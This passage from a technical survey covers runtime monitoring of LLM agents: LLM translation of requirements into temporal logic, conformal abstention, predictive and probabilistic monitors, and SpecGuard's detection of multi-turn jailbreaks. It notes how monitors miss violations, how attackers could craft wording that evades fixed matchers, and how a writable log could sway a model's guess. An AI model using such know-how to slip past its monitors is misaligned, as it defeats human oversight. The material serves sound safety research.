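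The failures clustered on a few requirements. One allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. If we merge the two conditions into one proposition, `restricted`, GPT 5-mini's formula was

G ((automatic ∧ ¬restricted) → X override_permitted)

This requires the system to permit an override when there is no restriction. It places no limit on overrides during a restriction, which was the point of the exception. The missing part is

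G (restricted → ¬override_permitted)

Another requirement was that the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% of all the formulas were correct.

### Comparing formulas through example traces

Two formulas φ and ψ are *equivalent* if they accept the same traces. A tool can establish this by showing that neither φ ∧ ¬ψ nor ¬φ ∧ ψ is satisfiable. If either is satisfiable, the tool can produce a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. Each of the two versions of the alarm rule in the previous section accepts a trace that the other rejects.

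| Trace | G (alarm → (stopped W cleared)) | G (alarm → X (stopped W cleared)) |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds while the robot is moving; it stops one step later and waits for clearance | Rejects | Accepts |
| The alarm and the operator's clearance fall in the same step; the robot drives on | Accepts | Rejects |

Someone who knows the robot but not formal logic can look at these traces and decide which should be acceptable. The tool described in *The Power of Reframing* uses the same idea for new temporal operators. But this method needs at least two candidates, and if both contain the same mistake, no trace will distinguish them on that point.

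Benchmarks can test whether a generated formula is equivalent to a reference formula, but a company that needs a translator doesn't have a reference. Using a single reference also counts other reasonable readings as errors. For example, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could mean that c must eventually hold whenever either a or b is false, or only when both are. On 36 difficult requirements, LTLGuard matched the expert's formula 50% of the time and gave a plausible reading 63.9% of the time. These figures exclude stored examples that overlapped with the test. Changing the formula attached to a retrieved example changed which reading the model produced, so a company could use its stored examples to set conventions.

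An engineer can also write traces by hand, but a few may not be enough. Xiao and colleagues list a rule that sending a message needs reconfirmation after the agent has read untrusted content. Their formula, with the tool names written out, is

(¬send U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send

The specification doesn't mention untrusted content. It therefore forbids sending without reconfirmation even if the agent has read nothing, and it accepts a reconfirmation that came before the untrusted content. This may be a simplification for publication. ContrAgent caught the violating trace built for the rule and raised no false alarm on the compliant one, so that test didn't expose the mismatch. A trace in which the agent reconfirms, reads untrusted content and then sends a message would have exposed it.

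### Is back-translation independent evidence?

*Back-translation* turns the formula back into English so that a person or another model can compare it with the original requirement. ContrAgent uses it to prepare formulas for human review. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score translations automatically. In its tests on LTL and signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 translated each instruction into a formula and then, with a different prompt, translated the formula back into English. GPT-5.4 judged how closely the two English sentences matched.

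Using the same model to write a formula and translate it back into English isn't a fully independent check. If GPT-5.2 confuses two operators in both directions, the errors cancel and the English matches the original even though the formula is wrong. But the back-translation prompt is about the formula alone, so it can still expose mistakes such as attaching a time limit to the wrong part of the sentence.

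Wang and colleagues measured how often each score ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Score | Signal temporal logic | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 63% | 69% | 87% |
| Judge comparing the instruction with the formula directly | 63% | 65% | 89% |
| Agreement among five repeated translations | 66% | 61% | 87% |
| Back-translation and agreement combined | 71% | 71% | 92% |

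SpaTiaL is a logic for the positions of objects, and its translator was a fine-tuned LLaMA model instead of GPT-5.2. Scores might have been higher on SpaTiaL because separate models translated into the logic and back, but the logic and the translator's accuracy also differed. The direct judge did slightly better than back-translation on SpaTiaL, which counts against the explanation based on separate models.

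Agreement among repeated translations is also weak evidence. In signal temporal logic, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when the repeated attempts agreed.

Back-translation can also restore an ambiguity that the formula had resolved. One instruction that the system accepted has the same form as "if the customer is ever flagged for fraud, never pay a refund", translated as

F flagged → G ¬refund

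Under this formula, a refund paid on Monday breaks the rule if the customer is flagged on Tuesday. The back-translation was that if the event eventually happens, the ban applies "from now on". Many readers would assume that the ban starts when the customer is flagged, which is a different formula:

G (flagged → G ¬refund)

Fixed rules, like those behind NeuroNL2LTL's stylised English, can translate a formula into English without a model. The result is stilted, and it needs brackets to avoid ambiguity. The rules as printed have none, so both (p ∧ q) ∨ r and p ∧ (q ∨ r) become "p and q or r".

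### Withholding doubtful translations

SCP-NL2TL uses the combined score to decide whether to return a formula or *abstain* (return nothing). It sets the cut-off using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to limit the rate of future errors.

Suppose the developers have n translations that they know to be right or wrong, called the calibration set, and will tolerate a risk α. They choose the most permissive cut-off for which

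(number of wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and a risk limit of 10%, the cut-off may accept at most 19 wrong translations. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability that a new translation is both wrong and accepted is then at most 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets and new instructions.

This is weaker than it may sound because the 10% is a share of all instructions, not of accepted formulas. If the system accepts a third of instructions and uses the full 10% allowance, about 30% of the accepted formulas are wrong.

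| Language, with a 10% risk limit | Wrong before screening | Instructions accepted | Accepted formulas that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaTiaL | about 15% | 88.9% | up to about 11% |
| Signal temporal logic | 48% | 34.7% | up to about 29% |
| LTL | 50% to 65% | none | – |

For LTL, no cut-off met the limit when the researchers pooled all difficulty levels, so the system abstained on everything.

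The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new instruction comes from the same population as the calibration set. A company that calibrated on refund policies couldn't rely on the guarantee for robot instructions. The paper also reports six tests within signal temporal logic where the new instructions were harder or easier than the calibration set. The risk exceeded the 10% limit in four of them and reached 15.1% in one. A filter that rejects unusual instructions before translation brought three of the four back under the limit, but the fourth stayed at 15.1%. In one of the three, the system then abstained on 39.5% of instructions.

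A formula counts as wrong here if it differs from the reference formula, but the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting references. The LTL and signal temporal logic instructions use placeholders such as `prop_1`, so these results don't cover binding.

ConformalNL2LTL, which Wang and colleagues describe briefly, builds the formula through a series of questions and refers those it is uncertain about to a stronger model or the user. It guarantees a rate of correct translations, but like other conformal methods, it depends on future instructions resembling the calibration set.

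### How people misread temporal logic

Human review is the usual last step, but people misread formulas too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a robotics researcher made a mistake explaining LTL in a talk without the speaker or audience noticing. Over two years, they tested 158 students who had taken classes on LTL and 29 researchers who had seen it before. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions and judged whether traces satisfied formulas.

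Greenman and colleagues found errors in all three tasks, most often in writing a formula from English. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Eleven of the students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate careless slips from misconceptions.

This somewhat supports having a model draft the formula and a person review it, since the person no longer does the most error-prone task. But the reviewer still has to read the formula correctly, and may miss a fault in a plausible-looking draft.

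Newcomb and Ochoa consider two aids for reviewers without training in logic. They had each model explain how the parts of its formula corresponded to phrases in the requirement, and found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas. However, a model's explanation of its own formula may describe the intended meaning even if the formula means something else. They also recommend ltl2timeline, which draws a timeline from the formula alone, so a model's explanation can't influence it. They didn't test whether either aid helps non-specialists find errors.

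## Can a monitor warn before a violation happens, and can a language model supply the forecast?

Even a monitor with the right formula may give its verdict too late to help. An LTL3 monitor considers every conceivable continuation of the trace, including those the system could never produce. A monitor can often give its verdict earlier if it has information about how the system behaves, which can come from a formal description of the system, records of past runs, or a language model.

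### When every possible future agrees

In 2012, Xian Zhang, Martin Leucker and Wei Dong defined *predictive semantics* for runtime verification. It adds a *behavioural model* M, a formal description of the event sequences that the system can produce. The verdict is *satisfied* if every continuation that M allows satisfies the specification φ, *violated* if none does, and *undecided* otherwise.

The words "that M allows" are the only difference from LTL3, but they let a monitor reach verdicts on more rules. For example, an ordinary monitor can never report a violation of "an approval eventually arrives", but if M specifies that supervisors never reconsider a rejected request, the predictive monitor reports a violation as soon as the supervisor rejects the request.

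*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this idea to a rover that inspects five points in a simulated nuclear waste store. If a radiation reading is orange or red, the rover must return to the entrance and abort. The behavioural model is written in Communicating Sequential Processes, a notation engineers already use to design robots, so a project may have a suitable model before anyone considers monitoring.

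The monitor first checks whether the model allows the latest event. If not, it rejects the trace and makes no prediction. Without this check, the definition would give such a trace both verdicts, "satisfied" and "violated", because the model allows no continuations of it. If the model allows the event, the monitor combines the model with automata for φ and ¬φ, much as in the LTL3 construction, and checks which of the two automata can still accept.

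| Run | Requirement | Verdict | Event at which the monitor gave it | Event that made the outcome explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mission | Complete the mission | Satisfied | 25 | 25 |
| Normal mission | Visit all five points | Satisfied | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading | Complete the mission | Violated | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | Abort after a dangerous reading | Satisfied | 10 | 11 |

The largest gain, eight events, is misleading. The formula for visiting all five points is satisfied once the rover has been sent to each of them, so an ordinary LTL3 monitor should give the same verdict at the same event. The gains of one and two events after a red reading are more interesting, because an ordinary monitor could never give those verdicts. These gains could give a human operator a little more time to plan another mission.

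Prediction took 1.64 of the 1.84 milliseconds that the rover's monitor spent on each event. The time per event rises steeply with the size of the behavioural model. On artificial, densely connected models, Ferrando and colleagues measured about 0.2 milliseconds per event with 10 states, 65 milliseconds with 100 states, and over 700 milliseconds with 200 states. Preparing the largest model took six and a half minutes. They attribute the slowness to their software rather than the method, and suggest replacing the predictive component with a faster one.

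All these verdicts assume that the rover follows its behavioural model. The monitor predicts an abort after a red reading because the rover always aborts then in the model, so it can't predict when the rover will depart from the model. This limits prediction for LLM agents, because nobody can list in advance what an agent will do. A behavioural model that allows every tool call at every step gives no earlier verdicts about those calls than LTL3 does. Predictive semantics is probably more useful for the predictable software around the agent, such as a ticket system that accepts no changes after a ticket closes.

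### Putting a number on the risk

Usually some continuations break the rule and others don't, so it helps to know how likely a violation is. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor, first released as Pro2Guard, that estimates this from recorded runs. It comes from the group that built AgentSpec and works as follows:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
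2. ProbGuard converts recorded runs into sequences of states and counts the transitions between them. In one example, 31 of 184 steps from the state with the stove off led to the state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%.
3. For household robots, it adjusts the counts so that a transition nobody has seen doesn't get a probability of zero. If n(s) steps began in state s, n(s, s′) of them led to s′, and the expert considers k(s) next states possible, the estimate is (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s)). A possible transition that never occurred in 30 steps, from a state with three possible successors, gets 1/33, or 3%.
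4. While the agent runs, ProbGuard computes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the current one, and intervenes if it exceeds a limit. (The paper states the limit as a minimum probability of staying safe, so a 10% risk limit appears there as 0.9.)

The second and third steps produce a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A small chain for the refund desk has three states. The agent is not preparing a payment in the idle state, is preparing one in the active state, and has submitted one without approval in the unsafe state.

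| From | To active | To idle | To unsafe | To done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.3 | – | – | 0.7 |
| Active | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Let r_idle and r_active be the probabilities of eventually reaching the unsafe state. Then

r_idle = 0.3 × r_active

r_active = 0.2 + 0.5 × r_idle

Substituting the first equation into the second gives r_active = 0.2 + 0.15 × r_active, so r_active = 0.2 / 0.85, or about 24%, and r_idle is about 7%. With a 10% limit, the monitor does not intervene while the agent is idle, but it does as soon as the agent starts preparing a payment.

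That warning comes before any rule is broken, but about three times in four the agent would have finished safely anyway. The refund desk also doesn't need it, because a gate at the payment system can hold unapproved payments and let the others through. Forecasts are more useful when blocking the last action would be too late, as with a moving car or the dead end in which the agent has opened the card file but still has to provide a confirmation.

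The monitor's behaviour also changes in steps as the limit rises. In this chain, any limit between 7.1% and 23.5% produces the same behaviour. A limit of 7% would interrupt every ticket at the start, and a limit of 24% would never interrupt any.

### What ProbGuard prevented, and what it cost

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on SafeAgentBench's simulated household robot, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions. They built each task's chain from 30 recorded runs.

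| Intervention | Risk limit | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the task | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the task | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the task | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the task | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model and let it choose again | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at a 10% risk removed nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. In at least 87% of those runs, the robot neither finished nor did anything unsafe. The warning in the last row includes the rule, the current state and the reason for the forecast. It kept four-fifths of the completed tasks and removed about two-thirds of the unsafe behaviour. That seems a better trade-off, although it depends on the model responding sensibly.

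The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. They covered seven scenarios that ended in a crash or a broken traffic law, and ProbGuard gave some warning in each. The tests also measured how often it raised false alarms on a separate set of safe drives.

| Risk limit | Warning time in the seven scenarios | False-alarm rate on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
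| 70% | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 30% | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning in the paper's abstract has little practical value because it comes from the last row, where the monitor flagged every safe drive. With no false alarms, the warning came less than a second before the violation in three of the seven scenarios, while the car in the earlier braking example needs four seconds to stop. ProbGuard usually warned earlier than REDriver, an older monitor that raises an alarm when the safety margin, measured using signal temporal logic, becomes small. But the paper gives no false-alarm rates for REDriver, so the comparison is incomplete.

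Thirty runs are also too few for reliable probabilities. By the paper's analysis, keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even a 10-point error is large when the limit is 10%. The idle state's 7% risk could be estimated at 17%, and the monitor would then interrupt every ticket.

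More data wouldn't correct a chain that leaves out something important. An agent whose request for approval has failed twice may be more likely to pay without approval, but the chain above gives it the same 24% risk on every visit to the active state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

ProbGuard needs an unsafe state to watch for, and a rule such as "a confirmation must follow every refund" doesn't define one. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) describes a monitor for such rules. It builds a Markov chain from only the states and transitions seen so far. Once a state has recurred, a run of that chain would satisfy the rule with probability either 1 or 0, and the monitor reports which, along with a confidence score. Fischer proves that the answer eventually becomes correct and that the score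 then grows without limit.

The proof requires a known minimum for the probability of every possible transition. If the minimum is 1%, the chance of missing a particular transition in 500 visits to its starting state is under 1%, so a long run without new transitions is good evidence that none are missing. But nobody has such a minimum for an LLM agent, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the answer may stay wrong.

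### Sampling what the agent might do next

A language model can forecast its own behaviour, because it can write out its next few steps without carrying them out. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use this in a predictive version of their monitor, TRAC. At each step, the agent's model generates m possible continuations, each k steps long. TRAC labels the steps and checks every continuation against the LTL formula. The estimated risk is

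(number of continuations that break the rule) / m

If the estimate reaches a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways. It can generate five candidate actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add a prompt reminder of what the formula still requires, such as "send a confirmation" after a refund. Or it can use an action from a second copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but no task.

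Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions in three text-based simulators, where agents delivered packages, cooked a meal or mixed paint. The agents received the rules at every step, and the monitor looked three steps ahead. Across 40 runs per method, at least one intervention reduced violations for every combination of model and simulator, with no significant loss in task performance. The best intervention varied, so a company would need to test all three on its own agent. The study compared the interventions only with no intervention, so the results don't show how much the forecast contributed, and a reminder at every step might have worked as well.

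The sampled share is also not quite the probability that the agent will break the rule, for several reasons:

- The agent acted at a temperature of 0.2, while the forecasts used 0.8, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. The samples may therefore include violations that the agent would rarely commit.
- The model wrote the later steps of each continuation without receiving new input. At the refund desk, a forecast made this way would leave out a malicious email that the agent is about to open.
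- Three steps may be too few. The refund desk's dead end begins when the agent opens the card file, but the broken deadline could come many steps later.
- Small samples are imprecise. If the true risk is 10%, a monitor needs 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. With three steps per sample, that means 87 generated steps before a single action.

Asking the model directly how likely it is to break a rule would take much less computation. Alamdari and colleagues propose this but don't test it, and their other experiments give some reason for doubt. They gave models artificial traces and asked whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart, and with longer gaps their accuracy fell almost to chance. The strongest models handled this rule well but did worse on a more complicated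 one.

To forecast a violation directly, a model must predict what will happen and apply the rule to its prediction. With sampling, the model only generates possible futures, and the formula determines whether each one breaks the rule, which seems safer. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

In these tests, each model forecast only its own actions. Ferrando originally proposed a more ambitious model that would learn from driving logs and forecast what happens around the car. Neither TRAC nor ProbGuard tests that.

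### Checking several forecasts at once

The monitor needs a way to combine forecasts, whatever their source, with what has already happened. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) divides each rule into a condition on the past and a requirement on the future. The monitor checks the condition once against the observed trace. If the condition holds, the monitor checks every supplied trajectory against the requirement and discards those that fail.

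For example, the refund desk could avoid its dead end with this rule:

- Past: ¬confirmation S refund. S means "since", so the condition holds if there has been a refund and no confirmation since.
- Future: ¬open_file W confirmation. The agent must not open the card file until it has sent the confirmation.

Suppose the agent has just paid a refund, so the past condition holds, and a language model proposes three ways to continue.

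| Proposed continuation | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the confirmation, open the file, close the ticket | Keep |
| Open the file, send the confirmation, close the ticket | Discard |
| Look up an order, look up another, look up a third | Keep |

The third continuation passes because it violates no requirement before it ends. If the future requirement were F confirmation, the monitor would discard this continuation, although a confirmation might have come at the fourth step. The engineer must therefore decide how to treat a trajectory that ends too soon, and Ulus includes weak operators for this purpose.

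The monitor checks each trajectory backwards, from the last state to the present, so it can use the same fast software as for past-time formulas. That software takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per state. At 100 nanoseconds, checking one rule on 1,000 trajectories of 300 states each would take 30 milliseconds. Ulus notes that a vehicle may generate thousands of trajectories, so checking them can take up much of a control cycle.

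The method works with any source of trajectories, including a language model, but the paper reports no experiments with one. The filter can't add a trajectory that the forecaster left out. This only reduces the agent's choices when the trajectories are its own plans, but when they are forecasts of what a pedestrian will do, the missing one may be the one in which the pedestrian steps into the road.

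### Calibration, changed conditions and delay

A 10% limit makes sense only if the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that a violation follows about one in ten forecasts of 10%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call ProbGuard's probabilities well calibrated. Their example is a difficult left turn, where the estimated collision risk for a slow-moving car rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle has priority. It makes sense that the risk rises, but they don't compare the percentages with how often the car crashed.

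Once a monitor intervenes, calibration is harder to check because nobody can observe what the agent would have done otherwise. A company could first run the forecaster without acting on its forecasts, while an ordinary gate still blocks forbidden actions, and count how often the agent attempted a violation after each level of forecast.

ProbGuard's forecasts may not stay well calibrated, because it doesn't update its chain while the agent runs. Suppose the vendor updates the refund agent's model, and the chance of an unapproved payment from the active state doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The true risk from idle rises to 14%, but the monitor still computes 7% and doesn't intervene there. TRAC's samples would reflect the update, since they come from the model in use, but they could still miss changes in the agent's surroundings. Predictive Varanus at least rejects any event that its behavioural model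 excludes, which signals that its assumptions have failed.

Forecasts also take time to compute, and they are useless if they arrive after the action. ProbGuard needed 430 milliseconds to compute a probability for the household robot. Storing the probability for each state in advance cut this to under 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. In the driving tests, the monitor took about 100 milliseconds, as long as one Apollo control cycle, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest running it once every ten cycles.

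For simple signals, a fitted curve may be enough to forecast a violation. In *Two Ways to See the Future*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) add two operators to RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. One extrapolates from recent readings, and the other waits for the actual value. Suppose a drone must stay above 5 metres and its altitude, measured once a second, is 12, 11.5, 10.5 and then 9 metres. A quadratic curve through these points reaches 4.5 metres two seconds later, so a monitor using the first operator can raise an alarm now. The second operator gives an exact answer, but only after those two seconds have passed. Using both would let engineers compare each forecast with the outcome and notice when the forecasts get worse.

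### Can the system simply discard bad forecasts?

Ferrando proposed discarding unreliable predictions and returning to classical monitoring, which he claimed would preserve correctness. Whether it does depends on what the forecasts can change.

The gate described earlier permits an effect x only if ux, the completed sequence u followed by x, belongs to the acceptable set L. If a forecast can add a refusal but never overturn one, the gate permits x only if ux is in L *and* the forecaster does not reject it. The gate still rejects everything outside L, so the earlier proof applies unchanged, however bad the forecasts are. If a favourable forecast can instead release an effect that the gate would have refused, a single wrong forecast is enough to break the rule.

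| Use of the forecast | Effect on the gate | Result if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send an approved but suspicious payment to a supervisor | Tightens | A customer waits |
| Switch to the trusted brakes at 60 metres instead of 44.8 | Tightens | The car brakes needlessly |
| Skip the approval check because the payment looks harmless | Loosens | An unapproved payment goes out |
| Delay braking until 42 metres because the person will probably move | Loosens | The car may hit the person |

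If forecasts can only make the gate block more actions, correctness holds even if bad forecasts go unnoticed, and discarding them only reduces false alarms. If forecasts can also make the gate allow actions it would otherwise block, the system may discover that a forecast was bad only after the violation, too late for discarding it to help. TRAC would likewise need an ordinary gate behind it, because its published algorithm carries out the replacement action before checking it against the formula.

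The proof also covers only rules that an agent can keep by doing nothing. The refund desk must send a confirmation within an hour of each refund, so a forecaster that wrongly holds back the message causes a violation. A forecaster shouldn't be able to veto the trusted fallback or an action that a rule requires.

Where an intervention breaks no rule, it can still do harm. Suppose intervening costs c, whether or not it was needed, and prevents a violation that would cost V. If the probability of a violation is p, intervening is worthwhile when

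p × V > c, or p > c / V

A 10% limit therefore fits a case where a violation does ten times as much harm as an intervention. For refunds, where an intervention usually means a short wait for a supervisor, 10% may be too low or too high depending on the amount. The limit should be much higher if an intervention means an emergency stop in fast traffic, which could itself cause a crash.

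## Can a language model help when observations are missing or need interpretation?

A monitor may lack information about events that have already happened. A record can be missing because the supervisor's system went offline for a minute. A record can also fit two events, such as an approval that arrives without its order number. Or it can be complete but need interpretation, such as a customer's message that may or may not give consent. A monitor can use logic to handle missing and ambiguous records, but it will block some legitimate actions as a result. Interpreting a message requires a person, text-matching rules or a model.

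### No label is not the same as "false"

An ordinary LTL monitor treats a proposition as false whenever its label is absent. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, question this assumption, using a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. One of its rules is that the rover must not return to base unless there is gamma radiation:

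G (¬gamma → ¬return_to_base)

In their sample trace, the rover returns at a step with no `gamma` label, so a standard monitor reports a violation. But the rover may have been right to return if the sensor's reading never reached the monitor. A monitor can also make the opposite mistake. The same trace satisfies a rule about moving on after finding no cut in a barrel, but only because it has no label for a cut. That label would also be missing if the camera were broken.

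Ferrando and Malvone address this by giving each proposition p two versions, p⊤ for "true" and p⊥ for "false". If an event contains neither, p is unknown. They also group propositions that the monitor can't distinguish and use one proposition to represent each group in the formula. If the rover's camera can't distinguish a cut from a rust stain, the formula uses one proposition for both. They call their monitor "rational" because it can also change what it observes while the system runs.

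### A gap where an approval may have been

Suppose the supervisor's system restarts while the refund agent is working, and one of the system's records is missing. The missing record was of either an approval or an irrelevant event, such as someone adding a note to the file. The three-state refund monitor can track both possibilities by storing every state it could be in.

| Step | Record | Possible states | Verdict |
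|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order: {} | Waiting | Undecided |
| 2 | Missing: {} or {approval} | Waiting, Cleared | Unknown (undecided or satisfied) |
| 3 | Refund: {refund} | Breached, Cleared | Unknown (violated or satisfied) |

In general, let S be the set of possible states, A the set of labellings that the next event could have, and δ(q, a) the state that follows q on labelling a. The new set is

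S′ = { δ(q, a) : q ∈ S, a ∈ A }

When the record is complete, A has one member and the monitor works as an ordinary monitor. An ambiguous record has the same effect as a missing one. For example, if an approval could be for order 17 or order 18, A has two members.

Later events may settle an "undecided" verdict, but they can't settle the "unknown" verdict at step 3. That verdict depends on a past event whose record was lost, and the monitor can't leave Breached or Cleared once it enters either state. Only the lost record can settle the verdict. If someone recovers it, the monitor can replay the trace from step 2.

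### What a model's guess would change

If the monitor sits at a control boundary, the refund at step 3 has not yet been issued. A conservative gate releases it only if it would be acceptable in every possible state. It isn't acceptable from Waiting, so the gate blocks it, and the possible states remain Waiting and Cleared. Because of the gap, the supervisor has to approve again, after which the state is Cleared in either case.

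This caution has greater drawbacks in other systems. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's plan before any step runs. At that stage, the tool often can't tell whether a value will come from a trusted source, and when it can't, it treats the value as untrusted. On 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, it stopped seven that the agent completed under CaMeL, a related system that checks values during execution. Treating unknown values as untrusted probably explains some of those seven.

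Suppose a language model reads the surrounding log, finds the agent's remark that the refund "has been approved", and infers that the missing event was an approval. The set then contains only Cleared, so the gate releases the refund. If such guesses are right 95% of the time, one in 20 refunds released this way has no approval, and anyone who can write to the log can influence the guess. If the model instead infers that there was no approval, the gate blocks the refund, as it would have done without the guess. The model's advice should therefore only be used to tighten a gate, because using it to fill the gap either leaves the outcome unchanged or removes the guarantee.

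The model can still help by looking for evidence instead of replacing it. It could search the supervisor's messages for the lost approval, or write the request for a new one. It could also rank unknown verdicts so that an auditor starts with the most suspicious. The monitor's state would change only when a real record arrived. Ferrando proposed in 2025 that models fill the gaps themselves, and he knew of no existing work that did this.

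### Turning messages into propositions

Consent, abuse and evasion appear in sentences, and no tool call reports them. Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled presented TemporalGuard, the conversation monitor described in *SoK* and *CaMeLoT*, in July 2026. A past-time rule for such a monitor at the refund desk might be

G (account_details_given → O identity_confirmed)

The temporal part is easy to check. The difficult part is deciding whether "yes, that's me, same address as before" makes `identity_confirmed` true.

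Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, report tests of a similar monitor on 10,075 conversations. It looks for jailbreaks that an attacker spreads over several messages. One of its ten rules is, in shortened form,

F (harmful_aim ∧ X (asks_to_continue ∧ usable_help))

The formula describes the forbidden pattern, in which a user states a harmful aim in one turn and writes something like "go on" in the next, and the reply then supplies usable details without refusing. The monitor raises an alarm when the formula becomes true. SpecGuard can also act as a gate by holding each reply in a buffer until it has checked the rules.

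None of the system's 15 propositions means "this conversation is a violation". Li and colleagues deliberately excluded such propositions because a formula built on one would only repeat the labeller's judgement. The labels come from 52 fixed text matchers and six more that connect a request to earlier ones, with no model involved.

The table compares SpecGuard with whichever of four guard models had the best F1 score on each test set.

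| Test set | Unsafe conversations flagged: SpecGuard / guard model | Harmless conversations flagged: SpecGuard / guard model |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% / 62.7% | 2.8% / 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% / 48.8% | 10.7% / 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% / 58.3% | 3.6% / 6.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard models, which had to judge each turn without the earlier ones. A better test of the temporal rules is to keep the labels fixed and compare results with and without the six rules that span two turns. Those rules caught 172 more unsafe conversations in the English set, with 14 extra false alarms, and 184 more in SafeMTData, with five. In the Chinese set they added only 25 detections and one false alarm, because the single-turn rules already caught nearly everything.

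Fixed matchers are fast (about 14 milliseconds per turn without a graphics card) and always give the same answer for the same input. But an attacker can search for wording that none of them covers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could make this easier. The test conversations came from existing datasets, not from attackers trying to get past SpecGuard.

A language model can recognise more ways of saying the same thing. In TRAC, Alamdari and colleagues found models very effective at labelling individual propositions. They report that small models used as labellers matched or beat frontier models that judged compliance directly. This fits their finding that models lose track of events many steps apart, because a labeller examines only one step at a time and the formula relates the steps to each other. However, their artificial traces used propositions such as whether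 an owl appears, which is much easier to determine than whether a customer has consented.

### How small labelling errors add up

A labeller that is right 99% of the time can still make a monitor unusable. Suppose a rule forbids unsafe messages, and the labeller wrongly marks a harmless message as unsafe with probability ε. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless steps is

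1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 1% and n = 100, this probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep it below 5%, the labeller can wrongly label only about one step in 2,000 as unsafe.

In English, SpecGuard raised false alarms in 10.7% of harmless test conversations, which averaged about five turns. That corresponds to roughly 2.3% per turn. If that rate held and errors were independent, about 68% of harmless 50-turn conversations would set off an alarm. Li and colleagues found no drop in F1 for conversations of five or more turns, but that is weak evidence about conversations ten times as long.

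Errors can also persist in the monitor's state. Under the original refund rule, one false `approval` label moves the monitor to Cleared permanently. If each step has a 1% chance of that error, there is a 63% chance that the monitor will have stopped protecting anything after 100 steps. Requiring a separate approval for each order limits the damage from each false label to one refund.

Requiring more than one piece of evidence reduces false alarms. If an alarm needs two labels on the same step, and each is wrong 1% of the time independently, the false-alarm rate is 0.01% per step and about 1% over 100 steps. Every SpecGuard rule needs evidence from both the user's request and the assistant's reply. The benefit shrinks if one misleading phrase triggers both labels.

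### Votes, thresholds and abstention

Real labelling errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that uses the same odd phrase in every message may cause the same error every time. In the extreme case, the labeller is wrong at every step of 1% of runs and never in the others, so the chance of a false alarm in a run is 1% instead of 63%. If errors tend to fall in different runs, the chance can be higher than 63%. The only bound that holds however the errors are distributed is nε, which is 100% for these figures and therefore useless. At ε = 0.05%, the bound is 5%.

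Repeated votes also help less when their errors are dependent. Three independent labels with a 1% error rate produce a wrong majority only 0.03% of the time, which cuts the chance of a false alarm in 100 steps to 3%. But if half the errors come from messages that the model misreads every time, voting can't remove those, and the chance of a false alarm in 100 steps is still about 40%. Repeated translations in the SCP-NL2TL tests had the same weakness. Using different models for the votes may help, unless they learned the same mistake from similar data.

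A labeller that outputs a score needs a cut-off, and the company can set it by the conformal method that SCP-NL2TL uses, counting whole runs instead of single labels. With 199 harmless recorded runs and a 5% limit, it picks the lowest cut-off at which no more than nine of them raise an alarm. A new harmless run then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, averaged over possible sets of recorded runs. This calculation allows errors within a run to depend on each other in any way, but it assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. It doesn't limit missed violations. The company could calibrate a separate limit for those on recorded attacks, but attackers have good reason to try attacks that aren't in the recordings.

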